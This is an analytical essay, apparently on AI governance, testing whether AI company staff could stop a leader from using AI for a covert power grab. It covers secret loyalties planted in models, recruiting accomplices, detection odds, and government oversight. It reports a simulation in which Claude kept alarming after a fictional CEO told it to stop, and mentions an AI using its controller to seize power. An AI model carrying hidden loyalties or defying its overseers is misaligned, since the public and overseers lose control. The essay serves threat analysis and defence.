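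*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version of steps 1 and 2. It argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed people to take part. The paper offers this as a warning about a slow loss of human influence, which could happen without anyone plotting it. A reader could therefore assemble the full staff-leverage argument from these writers' remarks, but none of them defends it.

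### How long a leader needs the company

As with the researchers in the 15-person company, a leader needs most of his staff only until he has a model good enough for his plan. His need for them may also be shrinking. During the November 2023 dispute, many OpenAI employees posted that the company was nothing without its people. *Machine organizations*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, recalls this and says that OpenAI could at some point be "something without its people". The company had just announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI also raised serious unresolved questions about the safety of AI systems that help build their successors, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

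Safety researchers may lose their leverage sooner than most other staff. *AI safety has 12 months left*, another 2026 post on LessWrong, points out that a threat to leave works only if leaving creates a problem the company can't otherwise solve. It suggests that the shortage of safety researchers might last 12 to 18 months rather than 24 to 36. These researchers are also among the people most likely to recognise a secret loyalty, so losing them would remove people who might notice one, as well as bargaining power.

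But some plots need the company to keep running for years. Davidson describes a plotter who builds a secret loyalty into AI systems and then waits for the armed forces to deploy them. Until then, the company has to win contracts, fix faults and release updates, and the armed forces are unlikely to buy from a supplier whose engineers have left.

The longer a plot takes, the more time observers have to expose it. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance each month that somebody exposes the plot, and that the authorities need three months to act. A six-month plot then has to stay secret for its first three months, so the chance that the authorities stop it is 1 − 0.96<sup>3</sup>, or about 12 per cent. A three-year plot has to stay secret for 33 months, which raises the chance to 1 − 0.96<sup>33</sup>, or about 74 per cent.

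The employees would keep working for the leader throughout those three years, because they would not know what their work was for. His dependence on them protects the public mainly by slowing the plot. That protection also weakens if AI takes over the observers' work during the wait.

### Whether staff would walk out

Nobody has tested step 3, and staff have sometimes stayed when they had reason to leave. Lovely cites a New York Times report that DeepMind's founders grew worried about what Google would do with their inventions and tried to break away in 2017. They stayed after Google raised their pay and their staff's. In 2024 Google dismissed 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government, so those who remained could see that they might lose their jobs for objecting.

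Staff motives may be changing too. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was concerned that new recruits were joining for the money rather than the mission. An employee waiting for shares to become valuable has a reason to believe an innocent explanation of what the company is doing.

Staff may also disagree about whether a power grab is under way. Davidson's typical plotter keeps trying to double the power he already has, and decides to seize control only very late. Wiblin adds that a group working with such a person could believe throughout that they were using AI to improve the world. There would be no moment when they all learned that their leader had begun a power grab.

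The reply is that an attempt to overthrow a government is far worse than a military contract, and that step 3 does not need everyone to leave. In the earlier example of a training run that needs 20 specialists out of 30, any 11 can block it by leaving. Eleven could easily leave if they had proof of a planned coup, but they are much less likely to if they have only seen a chief executive keep gaining influence in ways that their colleagues defend.

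### Whether the plot needs the same people

The overlap premise is true of some staff. A post-training lead or an infrastructure administrator may be essential to both the company and the plot, and the leader may have to tell that person what the work is for. The staff-leverage argument is sound for these few people if they are unwilling to help, but the leader can choose people who are willing.

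Choosing accomplices is hard, because few people who admire their boss would help him take over a country. Suppose 100 people have the skill he needs and five of them would knowingly join him. He can't ask them all, so he looks for signs of loyalty, such as whether they backed him in past disputes. If 80 per cent of the willing and 10 per cent of the rest show these signs, on average four willing people and 9.5 unwilling ones will look suitable. Anyone he approached would have only about a 30 per cent chance of agreeing, and anyone who refused would be a witness.

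The leader could learn more by moving slowly. Davidson says that coup plotters usually build trust in small steps, with everyone gradually showing more commitment to an illegitimate plan. If the leader added a second, equally accurate and independent test, the chance that someone who passed both was willing would rise to 77 per cent. But only about four people would pass both, and real tests of loyalty are unlikely to be independent, because someone who fools the leader once can probably do it again.

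Finding a willing helper is even harder when few people have the necessary skill. If each suitable person has a 10 per cent chance of being willing, a leader with 20 to choose from has an 88 per cent chance that at least one would help, compared with 19 per cent if only two people can do the job. Hard-to-replace staff therefore protect the public when the plot needs someone to use their scarce skill knowingly. A rare talent for designing the next model doesn't provide this protection if the leader can use the model without telling its designer.

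Adding accomplices does not always increase the danger to a plotter. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* notes that each recruit is one fewer potential whistleblower and gives the group more ways to act. Wiblin suggested that members could agree to let a loyal AI monitor them for signs of betrayal. Davidson thought AI might make lie detection possible, and that a clique could keep the technology to itself so that the public couldn't use it to check on the clique.

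He also answered Wiblin's question about nervous accomplices more directly, saying that one person with the right access might use AI to create the secret loyalties without accomplices. The overlap premise would then be false, and a leader would have no human helper who might refuse or betray him.

He would still depend on his AI systems, which might not cooperate either. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a simulated test in which Claude warned that a new Anthropic model appeared to have failed a safety check. A fictional version of Amodei rejected the concerns and told Claude to stop, but Claude kept raising the alarm and coached an employee on how to blow the whistle. One simulation is weak evidence of how Claude would respond to a real order. A leader with a helpful-only model might also meet no resistance.

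### Whether staff would find out in time

The misuse at FTX and Volkswagen lasted for years although several employees understood it and complained, so the discovery premise is far from certain. For a walkout to stop the plot, an employee who discovers it also has to convince a blocking group of colleagues, many of whom have seen nothing odd, before the leader can do without them.

Even then, knowing about the plan may not be enough for staff to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could notice they were losing influence to AI and still fail to stop it, because a company that grows richer can use its money to shape policy and public opinion, which helps it grow richer still. Their argument doesn't assume a plotter, but a plotter could benefit in the same way. By the time staff understood the plotter's plan, the officials they would turn to might depend on the company.

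If somebody exposes the plot early enough, a walkout may hardly matter. Police can arrest a leader even if all the staff keep working, and a court can order the company to shut down a model. A walkout matters more if the authorities won't act, since withholding work may then be the only sanction left.

The staff-leverage argument therefore confuses the two kinds of cooperation when it relies on how many people the company needs or how scarce its researchers are. Protection against misuse comes from a few people in particular jobs if the overlap premise is true, and from whoever happens to see the evidence if the discovery premise is true.

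### Whether fear of exposure is enough

A defender could give up step 4 and keep step 5. Exposure may often come too late, but a leader can't know in advance that it will, and fear of being exposed might stop him from trying.

Suppose success is worth *G* to him, exposure would cost him *L*, and he puts the chance of exposure in time at *e*. The attempt is then worth (1 − *e*)*G* − *eL* to him, which is more than nothing when:

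*e* < *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If he wants power as much as he fears disgrace and prison, a 50 per cent chance of exposure is enough to deter him. If he wants it nine times as much, the chance must be 90 per cent. The threshold is also higher if he expects a rival to seize power if he holds back. If the rival's success would be half as bad for him as exposure, and *G* and *L* are equal, the threshold rises from 50 to 75 per cent. The hardest people to deter may therefore include sincere ones who believe that someone worse is about to win.

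Davidson thinks one reason people in stable democracies don't plan coups is that they would have no chance of succeeding. Other people tend to find out about such thoughts, so they aren't worth having. If AI made success plausible, more people might start to consider a coup. A leader who gains power gradually may also never face the gamble in the formula. His early steps are defensible and carry little risk, and by the time he considers an illegal one, he may control enough of the company to think he is unlikely to be exposed.

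AI Futures Project suggests that a chief executive might also fear the AI itself. An AI that is loyal to him and an AI that is using him to gain power for itself would look basically the same from the outside. To misuse it, he would have to be unreasonably confident that he knew which one he had. The fewer people he involves, the more he has to trust systems whose goals he cannot inspect, which might deter a cautious plotter who had no fear of his employees.

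### A repaired argument

The argument is more defensible without the claim that the plot would stop the company. A covert seizure will probably fail if somebody notices and reports it in time, if people in key positions refuse to help, or if the public refuses to cooperate with the new ruler afterwards. A leader who expects any of these to happen has a reason not to try. Each of these claims depends on its own assumptions.

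| Part | What it assumes | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone outside the plot can see signs of it, understands them, and can reach a person able to stop the leader in time | AI doing work that people used to see, or reports that go to the leader's allies |
| Refusal in key positions | The plan needs knowing help from people who are hard to replace, and enough of them would refuse | Loyal appointees, AI that can do their jobs, or rules that the leader can change |
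| Resistance afterwards | The new ruler needs work that people can withhold, and enough of them would withhold it together | Automation of the wider economy, or nobody left with the authority to call a strike |

The leader has to get past all three safeguards. If he has a 50 per cent chance with each and they are independent, his chance of success is 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or about 13 per cent. But very capable AI would weaken all three at once, so together they protect much less than this figure suggests. Suppose it is equally likely that AI is advanced enough to give him a 90 per cent chance with each, or so limited that he has only 10 per cent. His average chance with each is still 50 per cent, but his chance of getting past all three is (0.9<sup>3</sup> + 0.1<sup>3</sup>)/2, or about 37 per cent.

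Researchers' bargaining power has little direct role in this version. A researcher's $5 million salary is good evidence that the company needs her, but not that she can see the training data or would report what she found there. An administrator on ordinary pay who can see the data and would report problems may protect the public more.

Scarce researchers can bargain for safeguards before there is any plot. They have influenced decisions about contracts and political donations that were made openly, and the rules on who can change a model's training are also decided openly. Davidson says that staff can support many of the necessary measures without mentioning power grabs, because the same measures protect the company from foreign spies and from insiders seeking personal gain. He also wants companies to automate research one team at a time, with people still overseeing each team, so that no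 single person can interfere with the whole system.

The best use of staff leverage against a covert seizure is to win a rule against unmonitored access while the company still needs its researchers. Such a rule might last after the company no longer needs them, provided the leader can't quietly repeal it. Lovely urges AI workers to think carefully about what to do with their leverage while they still have it.

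### How much governments add

Some forecasters who worry about power grabs trust governments more than staff. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a writer posting as nonplus (2026) estimates a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Routes led by an AI company leader account for about 8 percentage points of this. The main reason nonplus gives for not putting the figure higher is that a government can notice when one of its own companies is gaining too much power, and can step in.

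These are one person's estimates, based on gut feeling and a simple model whose inputs are also gut feeling, and nonplus gives wide ranges around them. They assume that AI far more capable than people arrives this century and reliably does what those in control of it intend. Someone who thought the first assumption 80 per cent likely, and the second 50 per cent likely given the first, would multiply 8 per cent by both probabilities to get about 3 per cent, then add something for any risk in cases where either assumption is false.

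The 8 per cent also differs from the chance of a covert seizure by an insider, because a leader who took over one country and soon lost it would not control humanity's future.

Other guesses are no more certain. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator at 2 to 20 per cent, assuming that AI itself does not take over. Davidson declined to give 80,000 Hours a number for the chance of a tiny group seizing the United States, but said he wasn't confident that it was below 1 per cent. These forecasters are considering different events under different assumptions, so the figures don't show how far they disagree.

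Unlike staff, governments can search offices, seize computers and arrest people, and they can do so without first persuading a blocking group of engineers to resign. The AI Futures Project thinks that a government that is concerned enough should be able to stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI from developing dangerous goals of its own. It recommends early transparency and, later, oversight that covers every employee and that nobody in the company can tamper with.

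But a government that could stop a plot still has to know about it, so reasoning that relies on government power has a gap similar to the one between steps 3 and 4. The government can easily see a company openly growing too powerful, but it might learn of a secret loyalty or a private use of the best model only if an employee reported it.

Its means of stopping the company could also fail. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, considers what happens if AI greatly accelerates AI research. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another, but if progress became much faster, the same gap would mean a far larger difference in capability. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's estimate of a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone brings three years' worth of progress at recent rates.

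The leading company's AI might then be so far ahead that no other system could defend against it, and the police and armed forces would have to rely on that company for protection. Cotra writes that people might have to depend "entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". If the AI put the chief executive's orders above the law, the government would in effect be staffed by foreign double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the armed forces.

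Cotra and nonplus do not directly contradict each other. Cotra describes what could happen if progress is very fast and gives no probability, while nonplus estimates how often governments would fail to stop a company across many possible futures. Someone who expects a sudden acceleration should be less confident that the government can stop a company, and may want a figure above 8 per cent.

A government may also be unwilling to act against a company it thinks it needs. In September 2026, Axios reported, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause AI development because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters". An official who believed this would want very strong evidence before shutting down the country's leading AI company.

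The government could be a partner in the plot. Most of nonplus's 23 per cent involves a head of government, and one of the two largest routes is a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. A commenter on Cotra's essay thought it much more likely that the state would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies, which would give the executive branch a lot of control over how their models behave. An employee who discovered such a plot could not safely report it to the officials involved, so she would need to go to a court, a legislature or a newspaper.

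Foreign governments are less likely to reverse a takeover. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that sanctions rarely restore democracy, even after coups in weak countries. Other states would have more reason to oppose a takeover of the United States, but they would have to confront a nuclear power.

Cotra's two proposals would each deal with one of the main routes to misuse. The first would require companies to let anyone buy any model they use internally, which would prevent exclusive access. The second would require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise. The first proposal could be dangerous for a model that is very good at hacking. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to keep such models from the public for safety reasons.

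Both proposals need a third party to check that companies comply. For the rule on training, inspectors would need to see the training records and question the post-training staff who know whether the records are complete.
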